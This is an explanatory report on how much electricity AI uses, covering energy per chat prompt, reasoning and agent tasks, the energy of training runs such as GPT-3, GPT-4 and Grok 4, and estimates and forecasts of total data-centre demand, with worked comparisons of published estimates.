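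The "median" here is one model's average energy per prompt. The researchers ranked the models by this average and chose the model that answered the prompt in the middle, rather than ranking individual prompts by energy. Suppose a small model uses 0.2 Wh per prompt, a large one uses 5 Wh, and the small one answers 49% of prompts. The median is 5 Wh. If the small model's share rises to 51%, the median drops to 0.2 Wh, although total electricity use falls by less than 4%.

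Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. They attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and most of the rest to busier machines. Those gains may well be real, but a change in which model handles the median prompt could also produce a large drop, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

### From 3 watt-hours to 0.3

Alex de Vries, who also publishes the Digiconomist index of Bitcoin's electricity use, estimated in 2023 that a ChatGPT request used about 3 Wh. He based this on the specifications of an older generation of chips and the reported size of GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT. The estimate is now out of date, but it may not have been far off in 2023. Google's 33-fold fall in energy per prompt implies that its median prompt still used about 8 Wh in May 2024.

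OpenAI's only figure comes from its chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in a June 2025 essay that the average query uses about 0.34 Wh (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not explain how the figure was calculated, what it included, or which models and what length of answer he meant. The figure is plausible because others have reached similar ones by methods they explain.

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) give the fullest of those explanations in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, published in *Joule* in 2026. They multiply a server's power by the time it spends on an answer, and then by the building's power usage effectiveness (PUE). Their standard server holds eight Nvidia H100 chips, can draw 10.2 kilowatts and typically runs at about 70% of that, or 7.14 kilowatts. If it generates 2,500 tokens a second across all its users, each token takes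 2.9 joules and a 300-token answer takes 0.24 Wh. A PUE of 1.2 raises that to 0.29 Wh.

The researchers ran this calculation 10,000 times, varying the answer length, power draw and overhead. They used benchmark speeds for three open models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The median result was 0.31 Wh, and half the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. For reasoning models, which they assumed would generate a median of 5,000 tokens, the median result was 3.91 Wh.

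The number of requests a server handles together, called the batch size, strongly affects these results. To generate a token, a chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, and with a large batch one fetch serves many users. Oviedo and colleagues conclude that estimates ignoring batching and similar techniques overstate the energy use of a query by a factor of 4 to 20. They all work for Microsoft, which sells AI services, but their formula and inputs are public, so anyone can redo the calculation with different assumptions. Their model assumes busy servers, and they acknowledge that it probably underestimates the energy used for very long answers.

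### Measuring open models and timing closed ones

Anyone with the right hardware can run an open model and measure how much electricity it uses. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for 40 models that produce text, images or video. A busy server handles many requests at once, so a meter can't show how much electricity one answer uses. The researchers therefore waited until the batch of requests was full, divided the chips' energy use by the number of tokens generated, and multiplied the result by the average length of an answer.

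They also compared their readings with common estimates that assume chips always draw their maximum rated power. These estimates were nearly always too high, in one case by a factor of 4.1. Energy use rises in proportion to the length of the answer, and one model's answers were 36% longer on average than another's. A model's size was a less reliable guide to its energy use. Phi-3 Small has nearly twice as many parameters as Phi-3 Mini but could use less energy per answer on a busy server, because Mini needs three times as much working memory for each conversation, so fewer requests fit in a batch.

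Batching, which means processing several requests together, can make two direct measurements of the same model differ. Elsworth and colleagues note a sixfold difference between two benchmarks of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, at roughly 1.7 and 0.28 Wh per prompt. The higher figure comes from the AI Energy Score, a rating scheme that runs one request at a time to keep its comparisons fair. Its results are therefore useful for ranking models but are a poor guide to how much electricity a large service uses.

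The ML.ENERGY readings cover only the chips. A later version of the benchmark measured 0.21 Wh per answer for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Multiplying that by 1.72, the ratio of total energy to chip energy in Google's study, gives 0.36 Wh, close to the 0.39 Wh that Oviedo and colleagues calculated for the same model.

Outsiders can't meter the machines that run closed models such as OpenAI's, but they can estimate the energy use from how long an answer takes. In *How Hungry is AI?*, Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) used published measurements of how long 30 models take to start answering and how fast they then generate text. They multiplied the total time by the share of a server's power that one request would plausibly take. They estimated that a short answer from GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, used 0.42 Wh.

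The estimate is weakest on each request's share of the server's power. The timings don't show how many requests the server was handling at once, so the researchers assumed eight. If an answer keeps a 5-kilowatt server busy for 2.5 seconds, it uses 0.43 Wh before cooling when eight requests share the machine, and half that when sixteen share it at the same speed and power. The researchers also guessed the hardware from each company's known purchases. Estimates have since become harder to make because, as Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026) point out in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data*, GPT-5 sends queries to different models depending on their difficulty, so an outsider may not know which one answered.

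Jegham and colleagues estimated that the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 use more than 33 Wh per long prompt. DeepSeek-R1 is an open model, so its figure can be roughly checked. The ML.ENERGY benchmark measured 7.45 Wh per answer, with answers averaging 11,287 tokens. Those tests used chips newer than the H100, and Oviedo and colleagues put the equivalent on H100s at 20.9 Wh. Adding the energy used by the rest of the server and the building would bring that to about 36 Wh. The prompts differed, so the match may be partly luck, but 33 Wh is believable for 2025 hardware. The difference between the two chip figures also suggests that one generation of chips can cut the energy of an answer by nearly two-thirds.

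### How far the estimates agree

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compiles 134 published estimates from 13 sources, recording what each one counted and what task it described. It then scales them all to cover the whole server plus cooling, multiplying chip-only figures by 1.72 and those that left out cooling by 1.13.

The 33 estimates for a short chat answer range from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a factor of about 100. Only five of them describe the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or a typical large deployment, and those five range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh, a factor of 1.8. They come from Google, Altman, Oviedo and colleagues, Jegham and colleagues, and the research group Epoch AI, whose estimate is 0.30 Wh. Most of the spread across all 33 estimates came from differences in model size and in how efficiently the models ran.

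These five figures are good evidence for a value near 0.3 Wh, but weaker evidence than five independent confirmations would be. Only Google's was measured on a working service. The three calculated figures make similar assumptions about hardware, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what Altman's includes. Scaling also has limits, because no boundary correction can allow for the extra efficiency of the best sites. When Bahi applied the factor of 1.72 to Google's narrow figure of 0.10 Wh, he got 0.17 Wh instead of the true 0.24 Wh.

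There is much less evidence for other tasks. Bahi's reference value for each task is the median of the estimates he considers comparable, and 12 of his 19 reference values depend on a single source.

| Task | Reference value (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | Seven estimates from five sources |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | Three estimates from two sources |
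| Question about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | Three estimates from two sources |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | Ten estimates, nine from one source |
| Very long input (100,000 tokens) | 40 | None given | One estimate |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | Three estimates from two sources |
| One task delegated to an agent | 150 | 60–290 | One person's logs |

The value for a reasoning answer comes almost entirely from Jegham and colleagues, so it depends on their assumption that a server handles eight requests at once. The value for video is the middle of three estimates, the highest of which is 220 times the lowest. All three are for open models, and no company has published measurements for a leading commercial video generator. It is clear why image and video models would use more electricity than chatbots. Chung and colleagues found that these models run chips close to full power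 and that a server can handle fewer of their requests at once, so each request accounts for a larger share of the server's electricity use.

### Why agents use so much more

An agent is a language model set up to carry out a job in many steps. To fix a bug, it may read a file, run a command, edit code and test the result. After each step, the user's computer sends back the outcome, and the model must process the conversation so far before choosing the next one. One typed prompt can therefore set off a dozen or more runs of the model, each with a longer input than the last.

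Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 2,000 tokens of text. The model takes in the whole text again at every step, so over 20 steps it takes in 780,000 tokens, although the text itself never exceeds 60,000. Over 40 steps it takes in about 2.4 million, about three times as many. To avoid repeating all that computation, providers store the results for text the model has already processed and fetch them at each step. These fetches are called cache reads.

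*Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) estimates energy use from the logs that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps on the user's machine. The logs record exact token counts but not energy. Couch started from Epoch AI's estimate that a query with 100,000 tokens of input and a typical answer uses 40 Wh. He assumed that a token's energy use is proportional to its price. An output token costs five times as much as a fresh input token, and a cache read costs a tenth as much as fresh input. This gives 390 Wh per million tokens for fresh input, 1,950 Wh for output and 39 Wh for cache reads. His median session used an estimated 41 Wh, and his median working day 1,300 Wh.

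Couch calls the price assumption "pretty silly", since prices reflect business strategy as well as cost, but he did get a rough check on the result. His usage came to about 75 Wh per dollar of tokens at Anthropic's list prices. Applied to the company's revenue of around $10 billion a year, that rate implies 85 megawatts for running its models, close to a separate estimate of more than 80 megawatts. That estimate came from the Epoch AI researcher whose work Couch had started from, so the two are not fully independent.

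Zeke Hausfather, who works at the payments company Stripe, repeated the exercise in August 2026 with much heavier use. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, he reports typing 1,138 prompts over eight weeks, which led to more than 14,000 model runs and 3.2 billion processed tokens. Cache reads made up 96% of those tokens, and the text the model wrote only about 0.4%. He estimates that this took 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh.

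Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how much energy cache reads use, which no provider has disclosed. A cache read saves the chip from repeating a calculation, but the chip still has to fetch the stored results from memory, and each new token takes more energy to generate when the context is long. Hausfather's central assumption was that a cache read uses 10% of the energy of fresh input, which gave a total of about 170 kilowatt-hours, roughly 110 of them from cache reads. He also tried 1% and 25% as limits, which gave totals of about 70 and 330 kilowatt-hours.

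Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh, some 15 times as much as Couch's, mostly because it processed more tokens. His typical session processed about ten million, roughly 17 times Couch's 600,000. A "session" is therefore an even less precise unit than a query, and "a task delegated to an agent" is not much better. Both men also use these tools far more than most people, as they acknowledge, so their daily totals don't represent the average office worker's use.

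Even with these doubts, an agent task uses far more electricity than a short chat answer. At Hausfather's lower limit of 60 Wh, one prompt to his agent used about 175 times as much. The IEA estimates that video, reasoning and agent tasks use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. Whether 150 Wh is a lot depends on what the agent achieves. Hausfather's laptop draws about 50 watts, so 150 Wh would run it for three hours. An agent that saves three hours of work at the keyboard may therefore add little to total electricity use.

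### From one task to total demand

One billion short answers a day, at 0.34 Wh each, use 340 megawatt-hours. That is a steady draw of about 14 megawatts, less than many single data centres use. Oviedo and colleagues get about 30 megawatts for the same number of queries because they add 31% for networks, spare machines and uneven demand, and count a realistic mix of short and long answers. If one query in ten went to a reasoning model, their total would rise to about 70 megawatts. Chat is a small load in all three cases. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional web search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now.

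To illustrate the possible scale of agents' electricity use, Bahi supposes that a billion people each delegate ten tasks a day to them. If each task used 150 Wh, the average draw would be about 63 gigawatts, or nearly 550 TWh a year, which is more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. With his full range of estimates for the energy per task, the draw would be between about 25 and 120 gigawatts.

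At Couch's 75 Wh per dollar, ten agent tasks a day would cost each person $20 a day, and a billion people would spend about $7 trillion a year. Agents can't spread that widely unless prices fall a lot, and much of that fall would probably come from using less energy per token. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been dropping at least tenfold a year. But a person who replaces one short chat answer with one agent task uses about 440 times as much energy, which cancels more than two years of progress at that tenfold rate. Cheaper answers may also lead people to ask for more of them, which economists call the rebound effect.

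### Is the typical query a useful unit?

Couch complains that the companies' figures for a "median" or "average" query leave out almost everything a user would need to interpret them, such as the number of tokens and whether web searches count. A more serious problem is that a median can't be multiplied by the number of queries to get the total energy used. If nine queries use 0.3 Wh each and one uses 10 Wh, the median is 0.3 Wh. Ten times that is 3 Wh, but the ten queries together use 12.7 Wh.

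Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, estimated how large this error might be for a university. They modelled six kinds of request, from general chat to deep problem solving, running on four model designs based on recent open models. The median request used 0.297 Wh, in line with the company figures, but the mean was 0.797 Wh. The most demanding tenth of requests used about 58% of the electricity.

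They then modelled an Australian university with 20,000 students, where students and staff send about 17 million messages a year. Multiplying those messages by the median energy per message gives 5.1 megawatt-hours, while the full model gives 17.3, or 3.4 times as much. In a 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents, the ratio rises to 15 because each message triggers more runs of the AI model and each run processes more text.

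Using the mean instead of the median and counting every run of the model corrects most of the error for 2026, and the estimate then accounts for 89% of the electricity. It accounts for only 39% in the 2030 scenario, where agents do a different kind of work from the chat and reasoning requests used to calculate the mean. For agents, even a correct average for one run is of little use unless the amount of text involved is also known.

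These factors come from a model, and Garland and Heneghan had no electricity readings from a provider to compare them with. They chose the mix of requests themselves and built the growth of agents into the 2030 scenario, so the factor of 15 follows from their assumptions and is not a forecast. The gap between median and mean is better supported. It appears within general chat alone, where their mean is 0.261 Wh and their median 0.140 Wh, and in the work of Oviedo and colleagues, whose total for a billion queries implies a mean of about 0.56 Wh against a median of 0.31 Wh.

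A typical-query figure is enough to show that a few dozen chat questions a day don't matter to a household's electricity use. But an employer can't use it to estimate what its programmers' agents use, nor can a grid planner use it to estimate what a million new users will need. Garland and Heneghan want providers to publish the mean energy for each kind of task and the number of model runs that a request triggers. For agents, the energy used by a cache read would be just as valuable, because most of the uncertainty in Hausfather's estimate comes from not knowing it.

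## How much electricity does it take to train an AI model?

Training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, took about 1.3 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. The most credible estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are 25 to 35 times as high, and xAI's Grok 4 probably used around 300 GWh in 2025. OpenAI supplied the measurements behind the GPT-3 figure. Outsiders estimated the other two because the companies that train the largest models rarely publish the necessary data. All three figures cover only the final training run and leave out earlier experiments, which often use more electricity than the run.

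### Two ways to calculate it

One formula starts from the machines:

Energy = number of chips × average power per chip × hours × PUE

The power per chip should include its share of the server's memory, fans and ordinary processors. A site that draws a steady 100 megawatts in total for 90 days uses 100 megawatts × 24 hours × 90 days = 216,000 megawatt-hours (MWh), or 216 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

Outsiders have to guess most of these inputs. They may know that a company has a 100-megawatt building, but not whether the 100 megawatts includes cooling, how hard the chips worked or how long the run lasted. If the whole site averaged 70 megawatts for 60 days, the run used 101 GWh. If the computing equipment alone averaged 100 megawatts for 120 days and the PUE was 1.3, the run used 374 GWh. When nobody has measured the power, *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, assumes that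 chips draw 60% to 80% of their rated maximum. That leaves out the rest of the server, and the chips use only about 40% of an AI data centre's power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

The other formula starts from the amount of arithmetic:

Energy = total operations ÷ operations achieved per joule × PUE

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so outsiders can estimate the total number of operations if they know the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on.

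In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) had the figures needed to calculate how much electricity was used to train GPT-3. Training took 3.14 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI told them that each chip had achieved 24.6 trillion operations a second while drawing 330 watts, which is about 75 billion operations per joule. Dividing the number of operations by this rate gives 1,170 MWh, and multiplying by the data centre's PUE of 1.10 raises it to 1,287 MWh.

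The achieved speed is the hardest input to guess. GPT-3's chips had an advertised top speed of 125 trillion operations a second but ran at a fifth of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Assuming the top speed would have given an estimate of about 250 MWh. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) assumes 27% of top speed, based on models whose developers had reported both the number of chips and the training time. That would give about 940 MWh for GPT-3, which is much closer but still more than a quarter too low.

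### The dispute over the 2019 estimate

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum published the best-known early figures in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). They trained several language models for up to a day each, recorded the power draw and multiplied it by the training times that the models' developers had reported. They estimated that training one large Transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, took 201 kilowatt-hours. They also estimated that a Google project in which software tried out thousands of network designs to find a better one used 656,000 kilowatt-hours and emitted as much carbon dioxide as about five cars do over their lifetimes.

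Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, put the search at 7.5 MWh, 88 times lower than Strubell and colleagues' estimate. Most of the difference arose because Strubell and colleagues assumed that the software tested each design at full size, on eight chips. It actually tested small versions, which cut the energy used per training step by a factor of 2.3, and gave them an eighth as much text per step. The two errors made the estimate 18.7 times too high. The remaining factor of nearly five came from Google's chips and data centre, which were more efficient than the ordinary chips and average data centre that Strubell and colleagues had deliberately modelled.

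The running time in Strubell and colleagues' table, 32,623 hours on Google's chips, was almost exactly right. But Google had not published how much power those chips drew, so they left that row's energy blank and instead estimated the energy for running the job on another company's chips, which introduced the error. With the 208 watts that Google later disclosed and a PUE of 1.10, their hours give 7.5 MWh.

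News reports added to the error by presenting the search as the training of a single model. Developers run such a search once and can then reuse the design it finds. Patterson and colleagues calculate that using the design for Meena, a Google chatbot, saved about 15 times the emissions of the search. The correction came from Google, whose reputation was at stake, and the people who had run the search helped write it. But Patterson and colleagues showed every step of the arithmetic, acknowledged that the original paper had scattered the relevant details, and thanked Strubell for suggestions.

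### BLOOM and the cost of making the hardware

A large research collaboration trained BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, on a French public supercomputer in 2022. *BLOOM* (2022) gives 433 MWh for the final run, a third of the GPT-3 figure. The two figures don't cover the same energy use. BLOOM's is the chips' running time multiplied by their rated power, which leaves out cooling. A PUE of 1.2 would raise it to about 520 MWh, still well below the GPT-3 figure. Newer chips explain much of the gap.

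BLOOM is also one of the few models for which researchers have estimated the footprint of making the hardware. In a separate assessment, Luccioni and colleagues attributed about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide to the electricity that the final run used directly. Including idle machines and hardware manufacturing roughly doubled the total, to 50.5 tonnes. Manufacturing accounts for a larger share of emissions where electricity is clean, as it is in France. Morand and colleagues attribute about a fifth of GPT-4's emissions to manufacturing, assuming that the model ran on average American power.

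### Conflicting estimates for GPT-4

OpenAI has not disclosed how much electricity it used to train GPT-4. Rottenberg and colleagues cite 7,200 MWh from an earlier publication. Morand and colleagues calculate 32,800 MWh, from 57 million chip-hours and a PUE of 1.2. Epoch AI estimates that the run drew 19 megawatts. If OpenAI used about 25,000 chips, as widely reported, 57 million chip-hours would have taken about 95 days, and drawing 19 megawatts for that long would have used about 43,000 MWh.

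The lowest figure, 7,200 MWh, is hard to believe. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which would mean about 810 billion operations per joule. The A100 chips that OpenAI is thought to have used could manage about 780 billion at their advertised top speed and rated power. They would have had to exceed that efficiency for three months, with no electricity left for the rest of the servers or cooling. Unless the run was far smaller than Epoch AI estimates, 33 to 43 GWh is a better range.

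People often compare the electricity used to train a model with the electricity used to run it, and the result depends heavily on which estimate they choose. Rottenberg and colleagues multiply 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries a day, the rate in July 2025, by 0.3 watt-hours each, which gives 750 MWh a day. At that rate, answering queries takes the following time to match the electricity used in training.

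| Estimate for GPT-4's final run | Energy (GWh) | Days of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted by Rottenberg and colleagues | 7.2 | 10 |
| Morand and colleagues | 32.8 | 44 |
| Epoch AI's 19 megawatts for 95 days | 43 | 58 |

The estimate also depends on the energy per query, and falls from 44 days to 23 at the mean of 0.56 watt-hours implied by Oviedo and colleagues. The comparison also mixes periods, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models were answering most queries by July 2025.

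### The largest runs and sites

Epoch AI estimates that the power needed for a leading training run doubled about once a year, from 4.8 megawatts for GPT-3 to 110 megawatts for xAI's Grok 3 in early 2025. For Grok 4, Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, says only that the final run used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans does in a year. If that meant household electricity, the total would be less than 20 gigawatt-hours (GWh), which Grok 3's machines would have used in about a week. The comparison makes sense only if it includes fuel for cars, heating and industry, at about 80,000 kilowatt-hours a person, which gives a total of a little over 300 GWh.

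*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), a paper by Google researchers, showed that better designs and chips had made it possible to match a 2017 model's quality with roughly 1/57 of the energy. But developers moved on to more capable models, and Morand and colleagues found that training energy grew exponentially across the 234 models they examined, despite the gains in efficiency. They see this as a sign of a rebound effect, in which developers use efficiency gains to build larger models. That is plausible, but investment in AI was also growing fast, so the trend alone can't show how much of the growth would have happened anyway.

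The largest data centers can now supply far more power than any training run with a published estimate has used. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic use, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts available for computing equipment (IT power). Colossus 2 in Memphis, which ranked first in September, has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824.

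These are also outside estimates, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The estimate for Colossus 2 is unusually well supported. Its owner, SpaceXAI, is part of SpaceX, whose stock-market filing describes clusters that add up to at least 830 megawatts of server power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) compares this with satellite images, which show enough cooling for about 850 megawatts and enough gas turbines for about 900.

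If one training run used all 946 megawatts for 90 days, it would take about 2 TWh, not counting cooling, which is more than six times the estimate for Grok 4. No known run has used nearly that much. SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and some of the chips may be in use for answering users' requests at any given time, so the site's capacity is only an upper limit on what one run there could use.

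EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, forecasts that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. A run drawing that much power for 90 days would use about 9 to 35 terawatt-hours. The largest American power plant can generate about 7 gigawatts, so Ostrovsky expects that developers may spread a run over several sites.

### What a final-run figure leaves out

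Before the final run, developers test designs and settings on smaller models, and some large runs fail or produce models that nobody releases. Strubell and colleagues reported the computing time for a language-analysis program that one of them had helped build. Training it once took 120 hours on one chip, but the whole project took 239,942 hours across 4,789 jobs, about 2,000 times as much. These figures came from the project's logs, so the mistake about Google's search doesn't affect them.

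The ratio of development energy to final-run energy is much lower for large models, because no developer can afford to repeat the full run thousands of times. BLOOM's final run caused about 37% of the project's computing emissions. Ostrovsky reports that final runs used less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same was true of GPT-4, developing it would have used more than 130 GWh.

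*Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a publicly funded Swiss project, provides one of the fullest recent disclosures. It reports about 1.1 GWh for the logged runs that extended the training of two existing models. The whole project was allocated 9 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 5 GWh, of which the logged runs make up little more than a fifth. Training the original models had taken roughly another 5 GWh. The developers estimated electricity use by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed 560 watts per chip, rather than metering it.

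Final-run figures also often omit work that comes after the main training, such as reinforcement learning. In this step, a model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored well. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026) describes such steps as a small fraction of the main training, but bases this on a method from 2022. Developers have since come to rely on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason and act as agents, so the fraction is probably larger now. Many developers also use existing models to write training text for new ones, and training figures rarely include the electricity for this.

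### The split between training and inference

Nvidia and Amazon estimated in 2019 that inference made up 80% to 90% of AI computing, according to Patterson and colleagues. Both companies were selling products for inference, and neither estimate measured energy. Facebook reported in 2022 that experiments took about 10% of its AI power, training 20% and inference 70%, according to Rottenberg and colleagues. Facebook was describing its own systems, but its figures cover many kinds of AI, including the software that recommends posts, and predate ChatGPT.

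No leading developer has published an equivalent breakdown for its chatbots and agents. Inference probably uses more electricity than the final training run of any widely used model, since even the highest estimate for GPT-4 equals only two months of queries. It is much less certain that inference uses more than all research and training combined. If development uses 130 GWh or more, queries take at least 175 days to match it, rather than the 44 days in the table. By then the developer is usually well into work on the next model.

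The share of AI energy that goes to training affects how developers should try to save energy. Patterson and colleagues consider a company that uses 10% of its AI energy for training and 90% for inference. If it doubled its training energy to get a model that needed 20% less energy per answer, its total energy use would fall by 8%. If the company started from an even split, the same decision would raise its total by 40%.

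Any published split between training and inference would also depend on how the company defined them. During reinforcement learning and when writing training text, a model generates answers as it does for users, on the same kinds of chips. A company would count much of this electricity as inference if it classified by type of computation, but as training if it classified by purpose.

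## How much electricity do data centres use in total, and how far can forecasts be trusted?

Data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity worldwide in 2025, a little under 2% of all electricity use, and those in the United States used about 192 TWh in 2024. Both figures are estimates, because few countries meter data centres as a group. Researchers count servers, chips or buildings and multiply by an assumed power draw. Estimates for recent years agree fairly well, but forecasts diverge quickly, and those for the United States in 2030 range from about 390 to 843 TWh.

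### Counting servers

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government research centre, produces the most detailed American estimate. For the latest edition, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) bought figures from market research firms on how many servers manufacturers ship each year. They assumed that servers with AI chips run for five years and ordinary ones for 5.7, and estimated that 30.9 million servers were running in 2024, 4.2 million of them with AI chips. They multiplied the number of each type by its average power, added storage and networking equipment, and multiplied the total by the buildings' PUE. The result was 192 TWh, or 4.7% of US electricity, excluding cryptocurrency mining.

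The average power of a server is the hardest input to find. Smith and colleagues calculate it as follows:

Average power = (power at work × utilisation) + (idle power × (1 − utilisation))

Suppose an AI server can draw up to 10 kilowatts, but draws 8 when working and 2 when idle. If it trains models and is busy 80% of the time, it averages 6.8 kilowatts. If it answers users' requests and is busy 20% of the time, it averages 3.2. If the server answering requests were instead busy 30% of the time and drew 30% of its maximum power when idle, it would average 4.5 kilowatts and use 41% more electricity than in the 3.2-kilowatt case.

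Nobody outside the companies knows which of these figures is right. In its previous report, from December 2024, Berkeley Lab assumed that servers answering requests were busy 40% of the time. Industry experts later told the researchers this was much too high, because companies install enough machines for the busiest hours and leave many idle at other times. In the new edition, the assumed share reaches only 20% by 2030. Another government laboratory measured the power used by idle servers at 20% of their maximum, and a hardware designer agreed, but other experts thought it could be 50% where companies keep machines ready to answer quickly.

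Shipment figures are uncertain too. Analysts often calculate them by dividing a chip maker's estimated revenue by an average price, which is difficult when the chips are made for one customer and nobody publishes the price. For custom AI chips, Smith and colleagues had only world totals, so in their main estimate they assigned all of them to the United States. Google runs some of its own in Taiwan and the Netherlands, so the American figure is probably a little too high.

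### Counting chips

Another method starts from sales of AI chips alone. According to Smith and colleagues' data, manufacturers shipped just over seven million to the United States in 2024, including all custom chips. If each drew 700 watts, together they would draw 4.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that chips use about 40% of an AI data centre's power, so the data centres would need about 12 gigawatts. They would use 107 TWh a year at full power, or 36 TWh at a third of full power.

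Chip sales are useful for forecasting because buyers order months or years ahead. But a chip can sit in a warehouse until a building with power is ready, and sales figures don't show where buyers will install new chips or when they will switch off old ones. The method also leaves out the ordinary servers that still make up most of the total. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, uses a chip-based model to project US data centre demand of about 118 gigawatts by 2030 and 207 by 2033 (Walton, 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*).

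### Counting buildings

Researchers can also estimate electricity use from a list of individual data centres, as in Muller's estimate, described earlier. Unlike a national count of servers, a list shows where the demand is, but its accuracy depends on the information about each site. Owners seldom publish how much power a building draws, and small server rooms inside offices and hospitals rarely appear on any list.

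Analysts can use satellite images to follow the construction of the largest data centres and count their cooling units. The IEA used such images to find that the capacity of data centres designed for AI had more than tripled in 18 months. In *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation of the IEA's work, Kauf (2026) counts 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 of them within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Images can show how much heat a site is equipped to remove, but not how heavily its computers are used. They also miss AI servers in rented rooms of ordinary data centres.

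A study in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026 estimated the electricity use of America's hyperscale data centres, the largest class, which are used for cloud computing and AI. *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026), by one of the study's researchers, explains that no public list of these sites existed. Her team compiled an inventory of 403, checked each against satellite images and estimated how much electricity it used between May 2024 and April 2025. They couldn't observe how hard the sites were running, so they calculated the total for several levels of use.

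Newspapers reported different totals from this study, which gives a range of 68 to 99 TWh and a central estimate of 82 TWh. Deccan Chronicle's *US Hyperscale Data Centres Consumed Nearly 100 TWh of Power* (2026) uses the top of the range, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* (2026) uses the central estimate. The central estimate is a little over two-fifths of Berkeley Lab's total for all American data centres in 2024. That share is plausible, since many companies rent space in smaller buildings or run their own.

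The study is most useful for what it shows about location. Virginia has 142 of the 403 sites and uses about 21 TWh a year, while Oregon uses 11 TWh, Ohio 9 and Iowa 7. Together, these four states account for more than half the electricity. Based on the mix of power plants in each site's regional grid, the study estimates emissions of about 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, with a range of 21 to 31 million. About 54% of the electricity came from fossil fuels. Dominici notes that a unit of electricity in Wyoming caused more than twice the carbon emissions of one in Oregon, so a national count of servers would not have been enough to estimate emissions.

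### Why AI's share is hard to separate

None of these methods measures AI's electricity use directly. A cloud data centre may run a chatbot, a bank's accounts and a film studio's graphics, sometimes on the same chips. AI chips also run the software that recommends videos, which not everyone counts as AI. Small AI models can run on ordinary servers.

The IEA avoids part of the problem by classifying each data centre as AI-focused or conventional. It estimates that electricity use at AI-focused sites rose by 50% in 2025, against 17% for all data centres. Kauf's presentation shows use at AI-focused sites tripling between 2025 and 2030 while use at conventional sites grows by 40%. The IEA projects that the total will rise from 485 to 950 TWh over the same period, which fits those growth rates only if AI-focused sites used roughly 170 TWh in 2025 and conventional sites 315 TWh. AI-focused sites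 would then have accounted for about 57 of the 70 TWh that the world's data centres added in 2025, and would account for more than half of the total by 2030.

The 170 TWh includes non-AI work done at AI-focused sites and leaves out AI work at conventional ones, so it doesn't measure AI's electricity use. Berkeley Lab classifies servers instead of buildings, so its AI figures don't match the IEA's. Oxford's Environmental Change Institute describes a projection for AI servers alone, which would use 220 to 532 TWh a year in the United States by 2030. The range is wide partly because little is known about current use.

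Smith and colleagues also assumed, on advice from the research firm Omdia, that training took about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and will take about 20% in 2030, with answering requests taking the rest. This is one of the few recent estimates of the split for the whole industry, but it is based on an analyst's judgement rather than measurement.

### Comparing the current totals

The IEA's estimate of 485 TWh for 2025 is 8% higher than the 447 TWh estimated by Gartner, a technology research firm. The two figures are close, given that neither was measured. Sources differ much more when one counts energy and another counts capacity, or when only one includes cryptocurrency mines.

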